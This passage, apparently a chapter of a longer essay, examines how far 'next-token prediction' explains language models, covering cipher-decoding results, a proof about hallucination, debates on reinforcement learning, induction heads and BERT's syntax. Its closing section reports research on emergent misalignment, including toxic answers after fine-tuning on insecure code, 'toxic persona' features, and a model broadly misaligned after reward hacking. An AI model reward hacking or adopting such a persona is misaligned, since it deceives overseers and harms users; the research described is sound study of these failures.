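The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is as text. Only one message fits a coded text, so the first factor should be zero for every other message, and the second should make no difference. But a trained network rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero, so some wrong messages remain possible, and the more common ones have an advantage.

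*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the journal version of the study, gives an example in which GPT-4 had to decode a sentence written in rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. The correct answer was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". In rot-13, "chanted" is "punagrq" and "changed" is "punatrq". Suppose the letters, as the model decodes them, make "chanted" 9 times as likely as "changed", but "changed" is 50 times as common in such a sentence. The combined odds are 9 to 50, so "chanted" gets a probability of only 15%. If the letters made "chanted" 999 times as likely, it would get 95%. The preference for common text therefore does harm only when the model is unsure of the letters.

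### Ciphers, sums and sorted lists

GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" It decoded 13% correctly when the answer was an improbable jumble of words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. These are GPT-4's results from 2023:

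| Common task | Accuracy | Rarer task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 1 | 82% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |

The first sum in the table converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so it appears often in text, while the second has no particular use. Reverse order isn't hard in itself, since GPT-4 correctly sorted numbers into ascending order 82% of the time and descending order 80%, and web text mentions the two orders about equally often. We can't blame the division of words into tokens either, because GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of a thousand single-token words.

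GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and below 3% on every other shift. When it failed, it often produced a famous quotation. For example, it decoded a message about a doctor of humanities, written with a shift of 10, as "To be or not to be, that is the question". This fits the formula, because a model that gets no information from the letters can rely only on how common each possible output is. The formula fits less well with GPT-4's better scores on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, since 13 is by far the most common shift in the web text that the researchers searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of shifts.

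This is the deflationary explanation at its best, because it predicts which of two similar tasks will be harder for a model. It is also more modest than the slogan "nothing but next-token prediction". McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models cannot do the harder ones. They add in a footnote that a model need not calculate the two factors in the formula.

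### What happened with reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained to work through problems in writing before answering. The training used reinforcement learning, the reward-based form of post-training. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On ciphers, o1 decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable ones.

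The gap between common and rare tasks had almost closed with o1. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4. The researchers suspected that the tasks were now too easy to show a difference, so they made some of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was again better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used far more tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, even though it got nearly all of both right.

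Later studies found traces of the same pattern. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o decoded every ordinary-language message with a shift of 3, but 80% with a shift of 6 and 68% with a shift of 9. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that better instructions helped most on the uncommon shifts and also helped weaker reasoning models, such as o3-mini on its low setting. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) measures which shifts a model prefers by having it identify the shift when the text gives no real evidence for any answer.

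The model o1 needed more tokens to join the second letters of words than to join the first letters, which suggests that the second-letter task was still harder for it. This difference in difficulty has lasted longer than the outright failures. A conclusion in 2023 that next-token predictors cannot join second letters would have been wrong within about a year.

### Why base models invent birthdays

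The other good explanation concerns hallucinations, which are plausible false statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They proved that a base model has to make such errors, by comparing two tasks. One is generating statements. The other is a yes/no test, in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution, half are false ones picked at random, and the model has to tell which are which. Any language model can take this test: we count its answer as "true" if it gives a statement a higher probability than 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. If the training text contains no errors, then

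generation error ≥ 2 × test error − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it classifies as true and their actual share of the training distribution.

Suppose the only statements are about the birthdays of ten people, and each true one is equally likely to come up. A model has learned eight of the birthdays, but the other two were not in its training data. It gives each of the eight correct statements a probability of 0.1. For each of the other two people, it spreads 0.1 evenly over 365 dates, or about 0.000274 per date. There are 10 × 364 = 3,640 false statements, so the threshold is about 0.000275, and the model rejects every date for those two people, including the right ones. It therefore gets two of the ten true statements wrong and all the false ones right.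 True statements make up half the test, so its test error is 10%. The statements it accepts have a total probability of 0.8, which matches how often they come up, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.1 − 10/3,640, or 19.7%. When this model generates statements, 19.9% of them are false.

The model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know" for the two people, but then its output would no longer match the text it learned from. Kalai and colleagues show that when δ is not zero, the model could lower its cross-entropy loss by rescaling some of its probabilities, so pretraining tends to make δ small. They also derive a rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The rule builds on Alan Turing's idea that if many things in a sample appear only once,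 there are probably many others that do not appear at all.

This explains the errors without supposing that the model is lying, since a liar has to know the right date. But the proof applies to any model fitted to the distribution of a body of text, whether or not it was trained by next-token prediction. Kalai and colleagues write that, for these purposes, the autocomplete view of language models matters no more than the fact that people also speak one word at a time.

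### Scoring that rewards guessing

The bound applies to base models, and hallucination is still avoidable. A program that looked up answers in a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Models still hallucinate after post-training, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the tests that developers try to do well on. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

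If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that is 20% sure of a date can expect 0.2 points for guessing and zero for admitting ignorance. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, and the same guess has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. This is an argument from incentives, and training the same model under both scoring rules would test it directly. If it is right, part of the explanation for hallucination is how people score tests, which "it only predicts the next token" leaves out.

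### A constant cannot explain a difference

In the 1980s, the leading language models were trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. Kalai and colleagues consider how a trigram model would finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, and it will be wrong at least half the time. A transformer can also use the pronoun at the start of the sentence. Both models predict the next word, so that fact cannot explain why only the transformer gets the pronoun right.

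The training objective alone also can't explain why later models do better than earlier ones. The base version of GPT-2 invented a president for 1880. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. Both models learned to predict the next token in pretraining, so an explanation of the difference between them has to include something that changed, such as model size, the text, the post-training or the chance to write out intermediate steps.

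The work on ciphers avoids this mistake. It compares a shift of 1 with a shift of 2, which differ in how often people write about them. These frequencies explain the results, and they matter because of the training objective.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

"Developers trained it to predict the next token" is an incomplete description of current models because they also go through post-training. How incomplete it is depends on what post-training does. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives the model new abilities or makes it use old ones more reliably.

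Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that the abilities are old. They let each model try a problem up to k times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

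An invented example shows how this can happen. A base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero. The average success rate per attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only A.

Lucky guesses could also produce the effect, so Yue and colleagues read the base models' working on the hardest school-level problems. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning. They concluded that the reasoning was already in the base model. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's answers did add reasoning that the base model lacked.

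Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, replied that the measure misses real gains. Training typically uses about eight attempts per problem. If even one succeeds, the chance of success per attempt is probably around 1/8, which makes the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts almost 100%. Further training on that problem cannot improve the score, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which hurts its performance on other problems. In their experiment, extending training from five passes through the problems to twenty raised single-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while accuracy with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

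They also found that some problems the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, the trained model scored higher than the base model at 256 attempts on difficult benchmarks.

The dispute is largely about what it means for an ability to be "already there". *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an expansion of ability as solving at least one problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. This definition is clear but very demanding, because a model that gives every token some probability will eventually write any proof, as will a program that picks tokens at random. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and rightly rely on their base models' success within a realistic number of attempts.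 But even if reinforcement learning only selects among outputs the base model can already produce, it can still contribute to an ability, just as natural selection contributed to the eye although it worked only on variants that mutation supplied.

Making existing skills more reliable can also produce what looks like a new skill. Suppose a problem takes ten independent steps, and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will complete all ten about six times in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning does build new abilities, by improving simple skills until the model can chain them together.

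Recent work suggests that how much the training objective explains depends on the base model. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), if the base model lacks the basic skills, reinforcement learning may not be effective until the model has had further training on suitable data. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that a behaviour is easier to teach if the base model already produces it fairly often, but that training could also teach behaviours the base model almost never produced if the reward was correct and gave enough feedback along the way. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) found that post-training pushes models that use tools over many steps towards solving a given task either always or never.

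Whichever side is right, we cannot tell from the pretraining objective alone which tasks end up at which extreme, because that also depends on what developers rewarded.

### Models that fill in blanks

Diffusion language models provide another test of how much next-token prediction matters, because they don't use it. The training program hides a random selection of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to fill the gaps from the words on both sides. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several each round, in no fixed order. Some of these models can answer questions and write code, so text models can acquire these abilities without next-token training.

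Both of the good deflationary explanations should also apply to diffusion models. The hallucination bound covers any model of a distribution of text. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* predicts that any such model will be biased towards probable answers, and that any system that learns from statistics will do better on common tasks than on rare ones. It leaves testing other objectives to future work.

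Other weaknesses do seem to depend on working from left to right. Kalai and colleagues mention the "reversal curse", in which models that learn "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". A model trained to fill gaps using the text on both sides might be less prone to this. McCoy and colleagues list the inability to change text already written, which results directly from adding one token at a time. A fair test would train two models of the same size on the same text, one to predict the next token and the other to fill gaps. Any errors they shared would have to come from something else, most likely the text itself or learning from statistics.

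### Why a trait was selected and how it works

Dretske's distinction between structuring and triggering causes has a counterpart in biology. Ultimate explanations concern why natural selection favoured a trait, and proximate ones concern how the trait works in a living animal. The nutcracker has a good memory because birds that found their hidden seeds survived the winter. That doesn't explain how its brain stores a location, since two species could meet the same need in different ways.

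Language models can differ like this too. Claude 3 had the same kind of pretraining objective as GPT-4, but it decoded some rare shift ciphers well. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* takes this as a sign that Claude 3 used a more general method, although its accuracy also rose sharply at the common shift of 13. The objective rewards a correct prediction whether the model gets it by remembering common ciphers or by counting along the alphabet.

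A system's history still affects how it works now. McCoy and colleagues point out that people get back pain partly because the human body plan evolved for walking on four legs, and that they crave fatty food because it used to be scarce. We would not expect either from looking only at what people do today. So when we want to guess where a language model will go wrong, it makes sense to treat it, as they recommend, as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems". But this phrase doesn't describe what the model does while it solves them, just as our four-legged ancestry doesn't explain how the knee works.

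### Alexander's levels of optimisation

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the slogan confuses several levels of optimisation. His comparison looks like this:

| Level | Humans | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What produced the learner | Evolution, which favours reproduction | Companies, which want profit |
| How it learns | By predicting what it will sense next | By predicting the next token |
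| What it learns | A model of the world, and methods such as carrying the one | Probably similar |
| How it carries this out | Patterns of activity in neurons | Patterns of numbers in the network |

Evolution could not fit everything a person needs into the genome, so it produced brains that learn. According to the theory of predictive coding, they learn by predicting their sensory input. A child learns to add partly because addition predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", but an adult doing a sum isn't thinking about the teacher's next word. Alexander concludes that people are predictors on the same level that language models are, and that the models are also more than predictors on the levels where people are.

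He admits that the popular comparison with evolution is slightly inaccurate, since reproduction belongs on the first row of the table and next-token prediction on the second. He uses it anyway because more people are familiar with evolution than with predictive coding.

The strongest part of the argument is that a process can select for one thing and its product can do something entirely different. For example, a monk takes a vow of celibacy with a brain that evolution shaped for reproduction.

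The comparison with evolution fails for output, because a language model doing a sum is still assigning probabilities to tokens, as it was trained to do, while a person doing a sum is not reproducing. Gradient descent also adjusts each weight after every batch of text, whereas natural selection acts on whole lives. We should therefore expect the objective to affect a model's arithmetic more visibly than reproduction affects ours, and the temperature sums suggest that it does. In 2023, GPT-4 could sometimes multiply by 9/5 and add 32 but could never multiply by 7/5 and add 31, so Alexander's claim that both people and AIs end up with "good, normal thinking" was not true of it.

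Predictive coding is a closer match, but it is a theory about the brain, and Alexander calls the parallel close rather than exact. A brain predicts mostly in order to act, while a language model's predictions are its output. Alexander's scheme also has no separate row for learning from rewards, although people learn this way and reinforcement learning now does much to shape the models. If predictive coding turned out to be wrong, Alexander could no longer say that people are predictors too, but he could still say that the training objective does not determine the method, because that claim does not depend on the brain.

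The weakest entry in the table is "Probably similar", because the same objective could also have produced a large collection of shortcuts. Alexander supports his guess with Anthropic's research on how its model Claude decides where to end a line of text. The researchers found that Claude uses curves in a six-dimensional space to keep count of the characters. This evidence comes from looking inside a model rather than from comparing how models and people came about.

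## What structures does gradient descent build that shape later learning?

Each step of gradient descent starts from the weights that earlier steps produced, so what a model has already learned can affect what it learns next. We can look inside language models for what Dennett calls cranes, which here would be structures that gradient descent produced and that then sped up later learning.

Researchers can show fairly easily that training produced a structure, by saving copies of a model during training and checking when the structure appears. Showing that the structure sped up later learning is harder. Nanda and colleagues established that their finished addition network used five frequencies to add by removing them. But a finished model may rely on a part that never helped it learn anything else, and it may no longer contain the structures that did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026)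 applies this caution to induction heads, the structures that researchers have studied most closely during training. Induction heads form at the same time as an important ability, but the timing doesn't establish that they caused it to develop. To find out, researchers have to intervene while the model is still learning.

### How an induction head completes a pattern

A transformer processes text in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text, and it depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

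Suppose a model has read A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token, and has to predict what comes next. The previous-token head adds to each position a record of the token before it:

| Position | Token | Record added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | comes after A |
| 3 | C | comes after B |
| 4 | A | comes after C |
| 5 | B | comes after A |

At position 5 the current token is B. The induction head compares B with the records and finds a match at position 3, where the token is C. It copies C forward, which raises C's score as the next token.

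The procedure works for any tokens, even random ones that never occurred together in training, so the two heads do not rely on a stored list of common phrases. In a standard transformer, the procedure needs at least two layers, because the first head must add its records before the second can compare them with anything.

### A sudden change early in training

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 models through training to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in its input without changing its weights. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

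In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the actual token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and there was also a bump in the training loss. One model became better at finishing the name "Dursleys" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the name recurs. It became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

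The induction heads and the improvement might have had a common cause, perhaps that the model had just learned to combine its layers, which would make many things possible at once. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the transformer. A head determines where to attend by comparing the current token with a "key" from each earlier token. In the new design, a head could blend each token's key with the key of the token before it, so an induction head no longer needed a previous-token head. One-layer models, which otherwise never improved in this way, now did, and deeper models improved earlier than before.

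In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads also removed almost all in-context learning. The researchers did not run this test on the largest models and had only about 15 saved copies from training, so their evidence there was mostly that induction heads and in-context learning emerged at around the same time. They also found a head in a model with 13 billion weights that copied random sequences and matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. This gave some support to their hypothesis that induction heads carry out most in-context learning in large models too.

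Dennett also requires that people could have predicted a crane or can explain it in retrospect, and induction heads meet this requirement well. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) reports that a simple equation predicts when the heads form. The equation uses only the length of the texts and the number of texts per training step, and it gives the same answer for models of different sizes. Whether the heads form at all depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens recur and how reliably the first token predicts the second. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a simplified transformer, the time needed grows roughly with the square of the text length. *Patterning* (2026) describes making the heads form earlier, later or not at all in a small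 model by giving some training tokens more weight than others.

There is good evidence that gradient descent produces induction heads, but Olsson's measure cannot show whether they are cranes. Completing repeated text is itself a form of in-context learning, so the heads could account for the whole improvement just by doing that, without helping the model learn anything further.

### Supplying the parts early

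In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened while training a two-layer transformer on a simple task. The model saw two handwritten characters, each with a label, and then one of the characters again, and had to give its label. The labels changed from one sequence to the next, so the model could get the answer only from the context. At first it learned to choose between the two labels it had just seen, which made it right half the time. Then induction heads formed, and its accuracy jumped to 99.99%.

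The researchers repeated the training while holding chosen calculations at their correct values from the start:

| What they supplied | What happened to the sudden drop in loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | It took about 200,000 training steps |
| The first layer's records of previous tokens | It took about 75,000 steps |
| The copying of the label | It took about 50,000 steps, after a short plateau |
| The records and the matching | It disappeared, and the loss fell smoothly |

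They concluded that an induction head needs three parts (the records, the matching and the copying) and that the jump comes from the way these parts depend on each other. They illustrate this with a model in which the parts multiply. In a version with single numbers, let a, b and c be how well the network has learned each part, with 1 as the target:

loss = ½ (1 − abc)²

Gradient descent then pushes a upwards with a force of (1 − abc) × bc. If all three numbers are 0.1, the force is only about 0.01. If c is already 1, it is about 0.1, and if b and c are both 1, it is 0.9. So a part that has already formed makes the others much easier to learn.

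This makes the previous-token head a better candidate for a crane than the induction head it serves. Training produces it, and the network learns the rest faster when given a working version of it. Some caution is still needed, because Singh and colleagues supplied a perfect version from the first step, whereas in normal training all three parts develop together.

It also raises the question that Dennett asked about sex: why would the first part arise before the second exists to use it? Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, suggest that previous-token heads are useful anyway, for example for joining the fragments of words that a tokeniser has split. They inserted the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model into a copy whose weights were still random. Some later heads in the copy immediately attended slightly more to the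 position that an induction head would attend to. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best head's score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. So a previous-token head can form because it is useful for something else, and then give gradient descent the beginnings of an induction head to improve.

A second experiment met both conditions for a crane more directly. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) kept each character's label fixed throughout training, so the model could solve the task in two ways. It could find the matching character in the context and copy its label, or learn during training which label belongs to the character and locate that label in the context. The model began with the first strategy and later switched to the second. Both strategies used the same attention heads in the second layer, and the switch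 happened in the first layer.

The researchers then trained new models on data that only the first strategy could solve. A model that started from random weights stayed stuck for a long time, but one that started with the second-layer and output weights from the end of the earlier run learned quickly. Those weights might have helped only because the earlier model had used the first strategy for a time. To rule this out, the researchers took weights from a run in which only the second strategy could work. These also helped if they came from between about 10 and 32 million sequences into that run. While the model was learning one strategy, gradient descent had built a structure that sped up the learning of another.

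The same structure later became an obstacle. Weights from after that period no longer helped, and a model that had fully learned the second strategy never developed the first, even when the researchers switched to data that allowed both. Dennett's definition mentions only speeding up, but a structure that training has built can also prevent some later learning. These results come from a tiny network, and researchers moved the weights by hand.

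### Do induction heads help to build other abilities?

People who use language models usually mean something more demanding by in-context learning. A prompt might contain "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", and the model has to infer from the examples that it should name the capital. It can't copy "Cairo", because the word isn't in the prompt.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion weights. A function-vector head's output encodes the task itself, such as naming a capital. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads but sparing the leading function-vector heads affected performance about as much as removing heads at random. Removing function-vector heads did much more damage.

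Induction heads could still be a crane despite this, because a crane does not have to remain in use once it has done its lifting. Yin and Steinhardt studied the training of seven models and found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and none had changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that the simpler induction heads are a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector heads, and they proposed testing this by removing induction heads during training. They also consider the possibility that some heads do both jobs.

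In a closely related test, Şahin and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights but ignored its loss on the 32% of tokens that could have been predicted correctly by copying from earlier in the text. After 5,000 steps, this model completed repeated random sequences only 13% of the time, compared with 94% for a normally trained model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens ignored at random, also reached 94%, so the first model's poor copying was not simply due to having less to learn from. By the end of training, only one of the first model's 128 heads had ever scored highly as an induction head, compared with 12 in the normal model.

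The model nevertheless learned tasks like the one about capitals, and at about the same point in training. Over 34 such tasks it averaged 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When none of the examples in the prompt had the right answer as its label, it did better than the normal model, averaging 22.1% against 15.1%. It also developed function-vector heads. So although many function-vector heads begin as induction heads, a model can evidently develop them without a sudden burst of strong copying heads.

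The stepping-stone idea could still be right, because the training made induction heads rarer and weaker without eliminating them, and accuracy was low in both models. A model with 2.8 billion weights gave similar results, but abilities may develop differently in much larger models. On present evidence, induction heads are a product of training and perform important functions, but the claim that they are cranes for more abstract in-context learning has failed its most direct test.

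### Learning brackets before English

Researchers can also build a structure deliberately and test whether it helps later learning. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of brackets before training them on English. In their most useful bracket language, every opening bracket must have a matching closing bracket, but pairs may cross, as in "([{])}". English has similar dependencies, where one word determines the form of another some distance away.

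A model with a billion weights normally needed 1.63 billion tokens to reach a certain loss on English. After a short period of training on brackets, it reached the same loss with 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. It also became better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Training first on random strings made the results worse, so the benefit did not come just from a longer warm-up. Training first on strings followed by their own copies, such as "123123", did not help either, although it might seem ideal practice for induction heads.

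To test whether the models reused what they had learned from the brackets, Hu and colleagues identified the half of a smaller model's attention heads that mattered most for the bracket task. After the model had learned English, this half alone modelled English better than the other half or randomly chosen halves did.

Gradient descent produced these heads, and the bracket training as a whole sped up later learning. It is reasonable to infer from their reuse that the heads caused the speed-up, but Hu and colleagues did not test this by removing them before the English training began. Going by its title, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found that the benefit holds up in larger training runs, but not because the model gets a head start on grammar. The researchers also chose the brackets, so the bracket training resembles Dennett's example of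 genetic engineering, a crane that people built deliberately. It does not show that ordinary pretraining builds anything equivalent.

### Grammar in masked language models

BERT develops a structure without such help. It learns to fill in hidden tokens, as diffusion models do, rather than predict the next one, so it is relevant to what gradient descent can build but only indirectly to next-token prediction.

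Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may connect "nests" with "ugly" and another may connect "nests" with "builds". Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, call this syntactic attention structure. It appeared abruptly during training, and shortly afterwards the model improved on a test of picking the grammatical sentence from pairs such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain", where the first is correct.

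The structure might have been a by-product with no influence on the model's grammar. Across training runs with different random starting weights, models with more of it were not better at grammar. So Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that either penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps the results were:

| Treatment of the structure | Loss on hidden words | Accuracy on grammatical pairs |
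|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the structure throughout training lowered grammatical accuracy by seven percentage points and prevented the abrupt improvement. Chen and colleagues conclude that grammatical ability depends on the structure. But guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the suppressed model still learned a good deal of grammar in some other way.

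A short delay did no harm and slightly improved the loss, though the advantage faded with longer training. After a long delay, the structure never formed as it normally does. By then the model had adopted a different strategy, which began to appear at around 6,000 steps, and it could not go back. Lifting the penalty while the model was adopting that strategy gave the worst results.

Training certainly produces this structure. Whether the structure speeds up later learning is less certain than it looks, because the penalty was still in force when the suppressed model took the grammar test. The model may have done badly because it could not use syntactic attention during the test, whether or not such attention helps a model learn grammar. The structure forms first and the ability appears soon after, which favours the view that the structure is a crane. To separate the two explanations, researchers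 could suppress the structure only after the grammatical ability has appeared. If the ability survived, the structure would have been needed only for learning.

### Emergent misalignment

Structures from pretraining can also affect what a model learns much later, during fine-tuning, when developers train it further on a smaller set of examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the best-known case, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on examples in which the assistant supplies code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and troubling answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. It did not appear when the researchers fine-tuned models on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples presented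 as educational.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces the effect to features inside GPT-4o. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the base model. This second network breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and also to prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by giving it a new character to play. Strengthening this feature in the original model, which had not been trained on the insecure code, made its answers misaligned.

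Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features connected with sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features connected with safety and with being an assistant. Adjusting single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in well-behaved models, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The team also searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text that activates the features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

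#### Would "gradient descent on insecure code" have predicted this?

Someone who knew only that gradient descent would make insecure code more probable could have predicted more insecure code, but would have had no reason to expect toxic answers to questions unrelated to programming. This description explains the results of the educational examples even less well, because they also trained the model to write insecure code but did not have the same effect.

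What the model had already learned suggests a better explanation. In ordinary text, a person who secretly adds security holes to someone else's program is probably malicious, and malicious people tend to say other unpleasant things. A teacher who demonstrates a security hole is not that sort of person. If pretraining gave the model features for kinds of character, fine-tuning on examples of secretly added security holes could strengthen the features for malicious characters, which would then affect its answers on every subject.

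An experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises, supports this explanation. Their model became broadly misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in its training tasks, which is known as reward hacking. The misalignment disappeared when they also trained the model on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour. The result therefore depended on what reward hacking meant in the text the model had learned from. An explanation that mentions only gradient descent and the rewarded behaviour is greedy by the five-step test, because it leaves out something that made a difference.

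*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explaining these results by treating models as if they were people. To study how the training examples generalise, it proposes measuring how similar the model's internal representations of them are. This approach is deflationary but not greedy, because representations are a level between the training procedure and the behaviour. It competes with the claim that the model has turned malicious, but not obviously with the claim that a feature for villainous speech controls the answers, since the similar examples could have that feature in common.

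The word "persona" may still suggest more unity than the models have. According to the persona selection model, post-training selects and refines one character, whose traits then largely explain how the model behaves. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that this theory does not predict how coherent the character will be after fine-tuning, or whether the character can explain everything the model does. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to keep different characters apart. To test this, it proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful examples while also training it to answer questionnaires in each character as the base model did. If the assistant still became villainous while the other characters stayed distinct, that would show that the assistant can change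 character without a general collapse.

#### Is the persona a crane?

The persona features meet the condition about origin. The autoencoder revealed the toxic persona feature in the base model, so pretraining had produced it before any fine-tuning on insecure code. Vetter and colleagues identified the kind of text that activates such features.

There is much less evidence that these structures speed up later learning. Strengthening or weakening a feature in a finished model shows that the feature controls the model's answers, which makes it a genuine intermediate level, but not that it helped gradient descent learn to produce insecure code faster. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* cites an argument that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. We would expect this if gradient descent could strengthen an existing feature more easily than it could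 learn a new rule that applies only to code, but the difference may have other causes. The experiment with reward hacking shows that earlier learning can redirect later learning, but it does not isolate a particular feature as the cause.

The fine-tuning rewarded only insecure code. The toxic answers to other questions did nothing to lower the loss, so they look like a by-product of the kind that Gould thought Darwinians neglected. The persona could still be a crane for learning to write insecure code, with the misalignment as a side effect. Researchers could test this by blocking the persona feature throughout fine-tuning and measuring how much more training the model needs to write insecure code as often as it does without the block.

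## What does a model compute before it chooses the next token?

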